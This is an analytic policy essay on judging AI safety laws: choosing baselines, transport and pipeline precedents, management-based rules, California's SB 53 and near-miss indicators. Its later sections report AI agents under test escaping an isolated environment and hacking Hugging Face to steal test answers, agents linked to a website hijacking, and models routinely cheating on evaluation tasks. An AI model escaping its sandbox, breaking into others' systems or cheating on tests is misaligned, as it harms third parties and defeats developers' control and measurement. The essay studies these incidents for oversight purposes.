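Suppose AI systems carry out one billion tasks in the year before a law takes effect and cause 20 serious incidents. Five years later they carry out four billion tasks and cause 30. The number of incidents has risen by 50 per cent, but the rate has fallen by 62.5 per cent, from 20 to 7.5 per billion tasks.

Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since developers have commercial reasons to make their models more reliable. If forecasters had projected a rate of 10 incidents per billion tasks without the law, they would have expected 40 incidents over four billion tasks. The actual number is 25 per cent lower than that.

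Suppose people doing the same work would have caused 3 incidents per billion tasks. Suppose also that one company's model played a part in six of the 30 incidents, but in five of those the culprit could have caused the incident just as easily with a rival's model.

| Baseline | Incidents to compare with the actual 30 | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year before the law, by count | 20 | 50% more | Is AI causing more harm than it used to? |
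| The year before the law, by rate | 80 | 62.5% fewer | Has the average use of AI become safer? |
| A projection without the law | 40 | 25% fewer | Did the law help? |
| People doing the same work | 12 | 150% more | Would people do this work more safely? |
| A world without one company's model | 29 | 3% more | Would withdrawing that model help? |

A hospital planning for casualties needs the count, a company deciding whether to give AI another job needs the rate, and a legislature deciding whether to renew the law needs the comparison with the projection, which is the least certain figure in the table. If the forecasters had projected 7 incidents per billion tasks instead of 10, the law would seem to have made things slightly worse. Even if the projection was exactly right and the law had no effect, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of 30 or fewer incidents.

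The rate is also flawed, because it depends on what counts as a task. A company that began logging every step of a job as a separate task could cut its rate by 90% without preventing any incidents.

Self-driving cars are an example of a count and a rate moving differently. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of recorded incidents stayed roughly flat from 2014 to 2025, while the rate per million miles fell between late 2020 and late 2024. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the rate is rough because it divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone.

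### Targets that reached their deadline

Governments have set improvement targets for transport for decades, usually measured against a past year. In 1997, after a series of airline disasters, a White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore called for the United States to cut its rate of fatal airline accidents by 80 per cent within ten years. The rate fell by well over half but missed the target. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group that worked towards the goal, instead tracked passengers' risk of death, which gives deadlier accidents more weight. It reported that this risk fell by 83 per cent.

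The group promoted dozens of safety measures, such as better warnings when an aircraft flies too close to the ground. Over the same decade airlines also replaced old aircraft with safer ones, and they would have replaced some of them without a national goal. Luck may have mattered too. If a country that starts with four fatal accidents a year cuts its risk by 80 per cent, to an average of 0.8 a year, it still has about a one in five chance of two or more fatal accidents in any given year. A reviewer who looked only at such a year would conclude that the country had missed the target.

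Sweden set its road safety target as a number of deaths. In 1997 its parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term aim that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads, with an interim target of halving deaths between 1996 and 2007. Deaths had to fall from 537 to about 270, but 471 people died in 2007, a fall of only 12 per cent. Traffic had grown, so deaths per kilometre driven fell by more. Sweden had also chosen the target before working out how to meet it, and measures such as barriers between opposing lanes took years to build.

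Three years after the deadline, Sweden recorded 266 deaths. By then it had more barriers, more speed cameras and newer cars, but a recession had also reduced driving, and the official figures no longer included suicides. The programme therefore looks like a failure if judged in 2007 and a late success if judged in 2010, partly because the definition of a road death changed.

Targets might save lives even when countries miss them, by keeping officials' attention on the problem. In 1993, the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik compared Norwegian counties and found that accident rates had fallen most in those with ambitious numerical targets. In 2006, S. C. Wong and colleagues compared road deaths in 14 countries before and after they adopted numerical targets, using countries without targets for comparison, and found that targets were associated with fewer deaths. Neither study assigned targets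 at random, so something else may explain the results. Governments that set targets may already care more about road safety and spend more on it, or they may set them after an unusually bad year, when deaths would probably have fallen anyway.

Britain adopted a new road safety target in January 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on self-driving vehicles, gives the target as a 65 per cent cut in the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 2035. The baseline is 2022 to 2024, and using three years makes one unusual year less likely to distort the result.

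All these targets relied on long records of deaths. Aiken and Brumbaugh (2023), in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*, explain that American analysts usually start from the number of people a hazard has already killed or injured, then estimate how many of them a new safety device would have protected. They point out that this makes it hard to evaluate risks that have not yet appeared in the record. An AI law could use a past year as its baseline for frequent harms such as fraud. For catastrophes, the baseline year would probably contain none, so a target such as an 80 per cent reduction would be meaningless.

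### Britain's law on automated vehicles

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets improvement goals for a kind of AI without comparing against past years. The transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles and use it to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that their use makes roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be.

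The first aim compares self-driving cars with careful and competent human drivers, and the second compares road safety with a projection of what it would be without those cars. A fleet could achieve either aim and miss the other. Suppose average drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, careful and competent drivers have 2, and self-driving cars have 3. If the self-driving cars replace 100 million miles of average driving, injury crashes fall from 400 to 300, so the roads are safer even though the cars are worse than a careful driver. Now suppose the cars have only 1.5 crashes per million miles, but are so cheap and convenient that people switch from trains and buses, and driving triples to 300 million miles, all in self-driving cars. The cars are safer than careful drivers, but crashes rise from 400 to 450.

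The two aims govern how the minister drafts the principles, so no one would breach the Act just because a fleet missed them. Consequences come through other powers, such as the minister's power to withdraw a vehicle's authorisation if it breaks a traffic law or no longer meets the standard for driving itself.

Section 38 of the Act also requires the UK transport secretary to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, assess whether their performance is consistent with the safety principles, and publish the conclusions every year. None of the AI safety laws described earlier includes a yearly duty as close to the law's own objective.

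That duty has not begun. The first reporting period starts with the first authorisation, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. The part of the Act on authorisation was not in force in June 2026, when the government published a draft statement for a consultation that closed on 9 September. The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations. If the first authorisation came at the end of that year, the first report would cover a period ending in late 2028.

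Another part of the Act, in force since 15 May 2026, lets companies apply for permits to run passenger services, including trials without a driver. But *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported on 4 September that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. Uber and the British company Wayve had started carrying paying passengers the day before, under ordinary private hire licences that require a driver in every car.

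### Should the standard have a number?

The Act allows the required level of safety to be "equivalent to" or "higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the government has proposed "equivalent to". According to the Department for Transport, this is already more demanding than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The proposed level also matches a draft United Nations regulation. In response to an earlier call for evidence, critics called it unambitious for machines that never get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter rule might delay the vehicles and the safety benefits it expects from them.

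Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. It added that risks differ between types of road and that some police forces have had problems recording collisions. It also said that crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

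The draft therefore describes how a good driver behaves. Its ten principles include obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and interacting safely with emergency services. This approach has an advantage, because examiners can test behaviour before a vehicle goes on sale. But the department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will crash as rarely as those drivers do and will make the roads safer overall. Self-driving cars can make mistakes that an attentive person would not, so the assumption needs checking against crash data.

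Under the draft, yearly monitoring will assess whether the Act's two aims are being met. The reviewers will face the same shortage of data that led the department to reject a number, and they will have no agreed benchmark. The government could reduce the problem by choosing the benchmark and method before the first report, even if it expects several years of inconclusive results.

### What Waymo's crash record can establish

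A study of Waymo's driverless taxis in the United States shows what such a comparison needs. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles, driven without anyone behind the wheel, to those of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. The largest improvement was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where crashes causing any injury were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval, 87 to 99 per cent).

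Waymo's staff led that work, but independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, 68 per cent fewer than the roughly 200 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

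The researchers could do this because federal rules require companies to report crashes and because Waymo publishes its mileage. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compared types of crash, which requires no mileage. It found that single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers', but this method cannot show which group crashes more often. A law that promised improvement per mile would have to require every company to report its miles.

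Both sides of the comparison must also record the same events. Self-driving car companies have had to report scrapes that few people would mention to the police, while about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported. IIHS researchers examined 736 crashes from all the companies and judged only 22 per cent serious enough for a comparison. Waymo's advantage was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent ideas of what people report to the police could be responsible.

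Empty cars make the comparison harder still, because they have no occupants to injure. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless cars in crashes had nobody on board. In the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the 38-point gap.

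Whether a self-driving car counts as safer than people can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. According to Waymo, people driving in the areas where it operates have 7.47 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.98 in Phoenix. A self-driving car with 4 per million miles would have injury crashes about half as often as people in San Francisco but about twice as often as people in Phoenix. The type of car people drive seems to matter less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the newest vehicles.

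Britain's baseline, the careful and competent driver, is much harder to measure against than any of these. Waymo has modelled how a sober driver with eyes on the road would respond to a particular hazard, but it can't calculate such a driver's crash rate. Police record how many crashes involve drunk drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. British reviewers could estimate the rate or fall back on the average driver, which is a lower standard than the one in the Act. They may also want British data. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee found that companies' safety claims rest on American studies and was not convinced that the results would carry over to London's complex roads.

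By June 2026 Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. It reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95 per cent, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

Deaths alone are still too rare to show whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. At that rate, human drivers would cause three or four deaths over Waymo's distance, although the national figure includes motorways and country roads, unlike Waymo's usual routes. If a fleet had halved the death rate, the kind of test used earlier for catastrophes would have only about a 16 per cent chance of detecting the improvement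 over that distance. Kusano and colleagues chose their outcomes partly because there were enough events to test. A law could likewise set its improvement goal for serious injuries and monitor deaths without setting a goal for them, provided the two tend to fall together.

### When every developer compares itself with the others

AI companies often judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, compares this approach with using a fixed historical baseline. Its survey of members' safety frameworks in June 2025 found that Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that existing tools did not. Microsoft and Amazon also looked at what a model added to existing tools, and Microsoft counted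 models that anyone could download among those tools.

This comparison makes sense for a single release, because withholding one more model will do little to stop criminals who can already get the same help elsewhere. But the baseline moves with every release. If a rule let each new model add up to 10 per cent to the existing risk, ten releases at that limit would raise the total to about 2.6 times its original level, even though every developer had followed the rule. The Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep".

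Risk can drift upward even when no single model adds to the risk from those already available. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can argue that its own makes no difference because the other is available. Both arguments are correct, yet the public would be safer if neither company had released its model.

Defenders of marginal baselines reply that a fixed standard would hold back careful companies while careless ones went ahead, perhaps with no gain in safety. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a standard fixed in 2023 would not reflect those changes.

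Some companies had tried to limit how far their standards could drift. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model without comparable protection, but only if it confirmed that this would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announced the change and stayed more protective than the competitor. Anthropic compared the risk a model posed without safeguards to a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the safeguards it required if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. If a company promises only to be safer than its least careful competitor, its standards can still fall when that competitor's do.

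A law can bind competitors at the same time, and a company that knows its rivals must keep the same safeguards has less reason to ask for an exception. Models from abroad, and models that people have already downloaded, would remain outside the law's reach. Legislators could let regulators consider marginal risk when they decide about one model, and still judge the law by whether total risk had risen since a fixed year. Someone would have to preserve that year's models and test results for comparison. Researchers could then give one group of volunteers the preserved models and another group current ones, and measure how much more of a dangerous task the second group could complete.

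## If a law prescribes processes, what can be judged?

Most AI safety laws so far rely on process mandates, such as duties to assess risks and publish safety frameworks. A reviewer can find out whether developers carried out these duties and, with more effort, whether they did so well and whether the work changed their decisions. It is much harder to establish whether the work made a catastrophe less likely, and reviewers in older industries have often been unable to do so.

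### Four kinds of safety rule

The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), written by a committee of the US National Academies, sorts safety rules into four designs. A rule can require a means, such as installing a certain valve, or an end, such as keeping emissions below a limit. Either kind can be "micro", addressing one contributor to a problem, or "macro", addressing the problem as a whole. In each cell below, the first example comes from the committee and the second is an AI equivalent.

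| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Install a particular type of valve; encrypt a model's weights | Keep sulphur dioxide below a limit; block 99 per cent of a set of dangerous test requests |
| Macro | Run a safety management programme; assess catastrophic risk and follow a plan to reduce it | Avoid a transport accident; cause no catastrophe, or pay for the damage |

The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are macro-means rules, because they require developers to manage catastrophic risk without requiring a particular level of safety. Many people call such rules "performance-based", which wrongly suggests that the regulator requires companies to achieve a particular safety result. Several committee members had assumed this when they started work.

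The committee treats a rule's objective and its design as separate choices. A regulator that wants to halve a risk could prescribe a technology expected to halve it, or require companies to halve it however they like.

### The case for management rules

Before 2010, American rules for offshore drilling consisted mostly of narrow technical requirements. Such rules work if the regulator knows what the dangers are, but rigs had become so varied and complex that many risks were specific to one rig. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. The government then required every offshore operator to run a safety management system, under which it had to identify its own risks, plan how to control them and check that staff followed the plan.

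The committee explains that such rules suit this kind of danger because no regulator can write a rule for every combination of failures. Catastrophes often begin with several small failures that would be harmless separately but combine in a way nobody foresaw. A company also knows its own equipment and staff better than an inspector does.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) make a similar case for AI. (Coglianese also sat on the National Academies committee, so the two works are not independent.) They compare fixed requirements to guardrails, which suit a road whose course is known. General AI models have too many uses and change too quickly for fixed requirements. For instance, if a regulator banned developers from using race as a variable, a model might still discriminate by postcode. Coglianese and Crum prefer a "leash", which requires companies to keep looking for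 and managing risks and leaves room for outside audits. They would add specific rules where the right precaution is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details to a user who asks how to self-harm.

Both works describe the benefits as uncertain. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which management rules reduced pollution and food poisoning, but add that good results are "never guaranteed". The Transportation Research Board committee says such rules rest on a presumption that steady attention to risk reduces the chance of catastrophes, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically". It also found too little systematic research on which designs work best for which problems.

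### Four findings about one risk assessment

Suppose a law requires a developer to assess, before each release, whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A reviewer applying the OECD's three tests, described earlier, would make four findings, because the function test covers both better decisions and better results, which need different evidence.

A reviewer can most easily judge whether the developer carried out the assessment. The reviewer needs a report that covers the required topics and has a completion date before the release.

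To judge whether the developer carried out the assessment well, the reviewer needs the test results behind the report and experts who can repeat some of the tests. For example, the developer may have tested the model only with its safety filters switched on, although users had already found ways round them. The reviewer can also check predictions. If the report predicted that the filters would stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests, but outside testers got through one time in five, the assessment was poor. This scrutiny is expensive. British and Norwegian regulators keep a large technical staff to examine offshore operators' safety plans before work starts.

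To show that an assessment changed a decision, a reviewer needs a record of what the developer intended to do before it saw the results. If the March launch plan had no limits on biology questions and the April plan, written after the assessment, did, the assessment probably mattered. Without the March plan, the developer could present any safeguard as a response to the assessment. If 40 assessments in a row changed nothing, all 40 models may have been safe, or managers may have made up their minds in advance. To find out which, the reviewer could start with the most worrying results and ask what managers did about them.

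To conclude that the assessment reduced harm, a reviewer needs a measure of the harm and an estimate of what it would have been without the assessment. For biological attacks, the reviewer is unlikely to have either. Evidence that the assessment changed a decision is not enough to show that it reduced harm, because the new safeguard may have blocked students and researchers while a determined attacker used another model.

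### Ten years of pipeline programmes

American gas pipelines are an example of how widely these findings can differ. Since 2004, operators of transmission pipelines have had to run "integrity management" programmes in populated areas. They must identify the stretches where an explosion would do most harm, work out what could cause one, inspect the pipe, repair defects and keep repeating the process. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reviewed the results in *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015) and found no evidence that incidents on these stretches had declined overall.

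That is not evidence that the programmes failed. The regulator began reporting the mileage of pipeline in populated areas only in 2010, so the NTSB could not calculate an incident rate there for the years before the rule. It could compare populated areas with other areas from 2010 to 2013, when populated areas had 7 per cent of the mileage and 11 per cent of the incidents (42 of 375). But that comparison is biased against the programmes, because a leak or explosion in a town is more likely to hurt someone or cause enough damage to be reportable.

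The NTSB did conclude that the rule had kept failures from corrosion and from defects in pipes or welds low. Inspections under the programmes mainly look for these problems. These problems caused 5 of the 42 incidents in populated areas and 95 of the 333 elsewhere. At the per-mile rate for other areas, populated areas would have had about 7, and a difference that small could easily be chance. However, incidents with other causes were more than twice as frequent per mile in populated areas, while those from corrosion and defects were not, so the programmes probably helped with the faults that inspectors were looking for. There is little sign that they reduced equipment failures or damage from digging, although the rule was meant to cover all threats.

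An operator could also have a programme and run it badly. Pacific Gas and Electric had one for the pipeline that exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people. The company's records of the pipe were incomplete and inaccurate. The company did not identify manufacturing defects as a threat, and it chose an inspection method that cannot detect a bad weld. Its reviews of the programme were superficial, and the state regulator did not notice the problems.

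State inspectors generally worked through a 132-page list of questions, which one of them called "basically a paper audit". In a survey of 22 state inspectors, only three said their state had a standard set of follow-up questions to make operators show the data behind their answers.

### Pollution plans and juice

Two other management rules have produced better evidence. In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants in states with and without these laws. Plants under the laws made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place, so there is evidence of different decisions as well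 as a better outcome.

Ramirez Harrington's *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* covers factories owned by large companies from 1991 to 2001. Those in states with reporting requirements and mandatory planning took more steps to prevent pollution.

Plants report their own releases, which weakens the evidence on pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. The gains may also fade. According to the Transportation Research Board, research that includes Bennear's suggests that once some companies have dealt with the easier problems, their planning becomes a paperwork exercise, which some people in the offshore industry call "pencil-whipping".

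The juice rule of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires producers to identify where contamination could occur and control it at those points. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. They used food poisoning records from 1998 to 2008 to compare the change in illnesses linked to juice with the change in a group the rule did not affect, a method called difference-in-differences.

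It is less clear that the planning prevented them. The same rule includes a micro-ends requirement that producers treat juice to reduce the most important germ by a factor of 100,000, which they often do by pasteurising the juice. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* credits pasteurisation, not the planning system. The estimate covers the whole rule, so it cannot show whether the planning helped. Similarly, if an AI law combined risk assessments with a fixed security standard and thefts of models then fell, a reviewer would not know whether the assessments had contributed.

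### Why catastrophe rules are harder to evaluate

The studies of factories and juice, like Greenstone's study of air pollution, had plenty of events to count and something to compare them with. The NTSB had fewer events to count and less to compare them with.

| Rule | Outcome to count | Comparison | Record from before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution planning | Weight of toxic releases, reported every year | Plants in states without the laws | Yes |
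| Juice safety | Illnesses, enough to detect a fall of about 500 a year | Illnesses the rule did not affect | Yes |
| Pipeline programmes | About 11 incidents a year in populated areas | Pipelines elsewhere, with different risks | No rate for populated areas |
| AI catastrophe law | Probably none | Few developers outside the law, or none | No catastrophes to count |

The benefit of a management rule is also hard to judge because most companies already manage their risks in some way, and the rule's benefit is only what it adds. The Transportation Research Board gives the example of a drilling company based in Britain, where regulators had required safety management for years. When the United States introduced a similar rule, it was hard to tell whether the company had changed anything important. The effect of SB 53 is hard to judge for the same reason, since the leading AI developers already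 published safety frameworks and some have also made commitments under the European Union's Code of Practice.

### Producing evidence as an objective

If nobody can show that a law has reduced catastrophic risk, legislators could give it a different aim. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report calls this an "evidence dilemma". SB 53 is supposed to ease it by making companies disclose how they manage risks and having officials check their claims.

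Before SB 53 passed, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Soon after it passed, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented the law as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* likewise describes California as starting with transparency to build an evidence base.

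Evidence can be valuable even if collecting it prevents no harm. Suppose legislators are considering a stricter law that would cost $1 billion a year. It would prevent $3 billion of expected harm a year if the risks are serious, and none otherwise. Legislators think there is a one in four chance that the risks are serious, which makes the expected benefit $750 million a year, so they reject the law. If developers' reports showed whether the risks are serious, legislators would pass the law only if they were. They would then have a one in four chance of gaining $2 billion a year, or $500 million a year on average. The reports would be worth up to $500 million a year, but they would be worth nothing if legislators would vote the same way regardless.

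This makes producing evidence a reasonable objective for an early law, as long as a reviewer could conclude that the law had failed to produce it. For SB 53, one sign of failure would be that officials in 2029 had learned little beyond what companies were already publishing voluntarily in 2025. Another would be that outside testers often got different results when they repeated a sample of the companies' tests.

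A reviewer could also look for incidents that companies failed to report. Suppose journalists and independent researchers find 20 incidents that companies should have reported, and only 5 are in the state's files. Companies may then be reporting about a quarter of what they should, although incidents that reach the press may not be typical.

Legislators can ignore good evidence, so their never using it would be a weaker sign of failure. But if officials could not name any decision the reports might change, collecting them would be hard to justify.

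Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One contributor has since joined Anthropic and another the state office that receives the incident reports, so someone outside both organizations should judge whether the approach has worked.

### Would paperwork count as success?

A company could satisfy a law that requires evidence by publishing long documents that reveal very little. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the AI policy advocacy group ARI, argues that California's law gives officials no systematic way to verify compliance, so they would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

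The objection is decisive against a review that counts frameworks and reports. It is weaker against a review that repeats tests and looks for unreported incidents, because a vague framework would not help a company pass. But that kind of review needs access to models and test data, and if a law gives nobody this access, its objective is hard to check.

Audits are the usual remedy. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The pipeline inspectors' 132-page list suggests that audits can become paperwork too. A well-written document is much less likely to satisfy an auditor who reruns the developer's tests than one who only checks that the document exists.

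A law could also succeed at producing evidence while the danger grew. If reports in 2029 showed that new models were far more useful to attackers, SB 53 would have produced the evidence its defenders wanted, but California would still have to decide what to do about the models.

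## Which smaller events and measurements can stand in for catastrophes?

A reviewer who has no catastrophes to count can look at precursors, which are smaller events that could have led to a catastrophe, such as near misses, or at measurements such as test scores and forecasts. A good substitute can be observed often enough to track, rises and falls with the risk of catastrophe, and is hard for companies or officials to manipulate.

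Frequency is the easiest of these to satisfy. In the earlier example, a reviewer needed nearly 200 years to detect a halving of catastrophes that had been happening once a decade. American nuclear plants have about seven precursors a year, and at that rate the same test would take less than three years. But the reviewer would know only that precursors had halved. To conclude that catastrophes had also become half as likely, they would need to know that the two rise and fall together.

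### How the NRC scores near misses

In 1978 an expert committee urged the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, to learn more from what went wrong at working reactors. After the accident at Three Mile Island the following year, the NRC set up a programme to do so.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the steps. Plants report certain failures and shutdowns, and a national laboratory screens out about 85 per cent of the reports. An analyst reviews the rest and, if an event still looks serious, adjusts a computer model of that plant to match what happened. The analyst sets the equipment that broke as failed and leaves the equipment that worked with its ordinary chance of failing. The model then gives the probability that the event would have ended in damage to the reactor core.

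At the plant described earlier, the emergency generators and the last backup each fail 1 time in 100. If the plant loses outside power and the generators start, the event scores 1 in 10,000. If the generators fail but the backup works, it scores 1 in 100.

The NRC also scores faults that someone finds before they cause harm. Suppose the generators were broken for a month without anyone noticing. A plant that loses power once every ten years has about a 1 in 120 chance of losing it in that month, so the fault added roughly 1 in 12,000 to the risk of core damage.

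An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. One of the NRC's yearly performance goals is to prevent precursors of high safety significance, and the agency reports the significant ones to Congress.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of the events and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection, because the plant had not filed a report. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. An earlier NRC report counted 138 in a decade.

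Two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. The NRC therefore tracks the combined risk from precursors each year as well as their number.

Precursors can reveal an improvement that the record of catastrophes does not show. The NRC lists six significant precursors from 1986 to 2002 and none since. The last was at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where the lid of the reactor vessel had deteriorated and other safety equipment might not have worked. The NRC put the added risk at 6 in 1,000. In the year to September 2025, NRC staff found no nuclear plant event serious enough to report to Congress. If the rate of significant precursors had never changed, the chance that all six would fall in the first 17 of the 40 years from 1986 to 2025 would be under 1 per cent.

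So significant precursors very probably became rarer, although the list can't show who caused the decline. In its 2024 report, the NRC treats the absence of a rising trend as a sign that its oversight remains effective, but the plants' owners could equally well have produced that result on their own.

### When near misses mislead

Halving the number of near misses would halve the number of accidents only if both had the same causes. Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have long assumed that only chance separates the two, an idea that the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) traces to 1931. But the precautions that prevent falls and crushed fingers do little to prevent an oil well blowout. On the day the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, visiting executives were praising its crew for seven years without an injury serious enough to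 keep anyone off work for a day.

The Transportation Research Board committee warned that precursors, such as near misses, may correlate too weakly with major accidents to support enforceable limits. A regulator that fined companies for exceeding a set number of near misses might punish a safe company and reassure a dangerous one. The weak correlation does less harm if the regulator uses the count only to decide where to inspect.

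AI regulators have nothing like the NRC's model of each plant, but they could begin with a cruder scale based on which safeguards failed and which held. A model that gets out of its test environment but can't reach the internet would score lower than one that gets online and breaks into another company's systems.

### The hack that California did not count

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in an environment cut off from the internet and with some safety filters switched off. Agents running on two of the models exploited an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, and Fortune (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions.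 Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the hack to the state. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare the hack with the law's four kinds of reportable incident. Three require death, injury or enormous damage. The other covers a model that deceives its developer, but the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which they thought would be the hardest condition to meet. At a hearing in August, a state emergency official said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. New York and Illinois define reportable incidents in the same way.

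OpenAI did report the hack to the European Union's AI Office. The European Commission interprets the AI Act's reporting duty to include serious cybersecurity breaches, as LawAI explains. A reviewer who relied on official files would therefore find the incident in the EU's records but not in California's. This incident was in the news, but others may stay hidden. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Nobody had disclosed the hijacking, and SB 53 did not cover it either.

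California may now widen its definition, since Governor Newsom has ordered officials to recommend changes. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, but only for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). LawAI would go further and include near misses and any case where a model gets round its developer's controls, even if it does no harm.

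LawAI's preference for observable events would help a later reviewer. It is much easier for a developer to establish that an agent left its test environment than to judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially" increased. But any wider definition will produce more reports. To keep the record comparable over time, officials could mark which new reports would also have qualified under the old definition.

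### Four candidates for AI

Reported incidents are one possible substitute for AI catastrophes. Reviewers could also use independent safety tests, security breaches at developers, and expert forecasts.

| Indicator | Often enough to count? | Link to catastrophic risk | How people could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | Yes, if the definition includes near misses | Strong for some kinds, such as escapes | Not looking for incidents, or classifying them as minor |
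| Independent safety tests | Yes | Uncertain outside the test | Training models on similar tests |
| Theft of model weights | Probably not | Strong | Failing to detect or disclose thefts |
| Expert forecasts | Available at any time | Direct, but a matter of judgement | Choosing a sympathetic panel |

Safety tests supply the most data, because testers can repeat them as often as their budgets allow. How much the data reveal about catastrophic risk depends on what the tests measure. For example, Arnold and Llerena recount that the research organisation METR found AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Cheating is somewhat connected to catastrophic risk, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. But a model's cheating reveals little about whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

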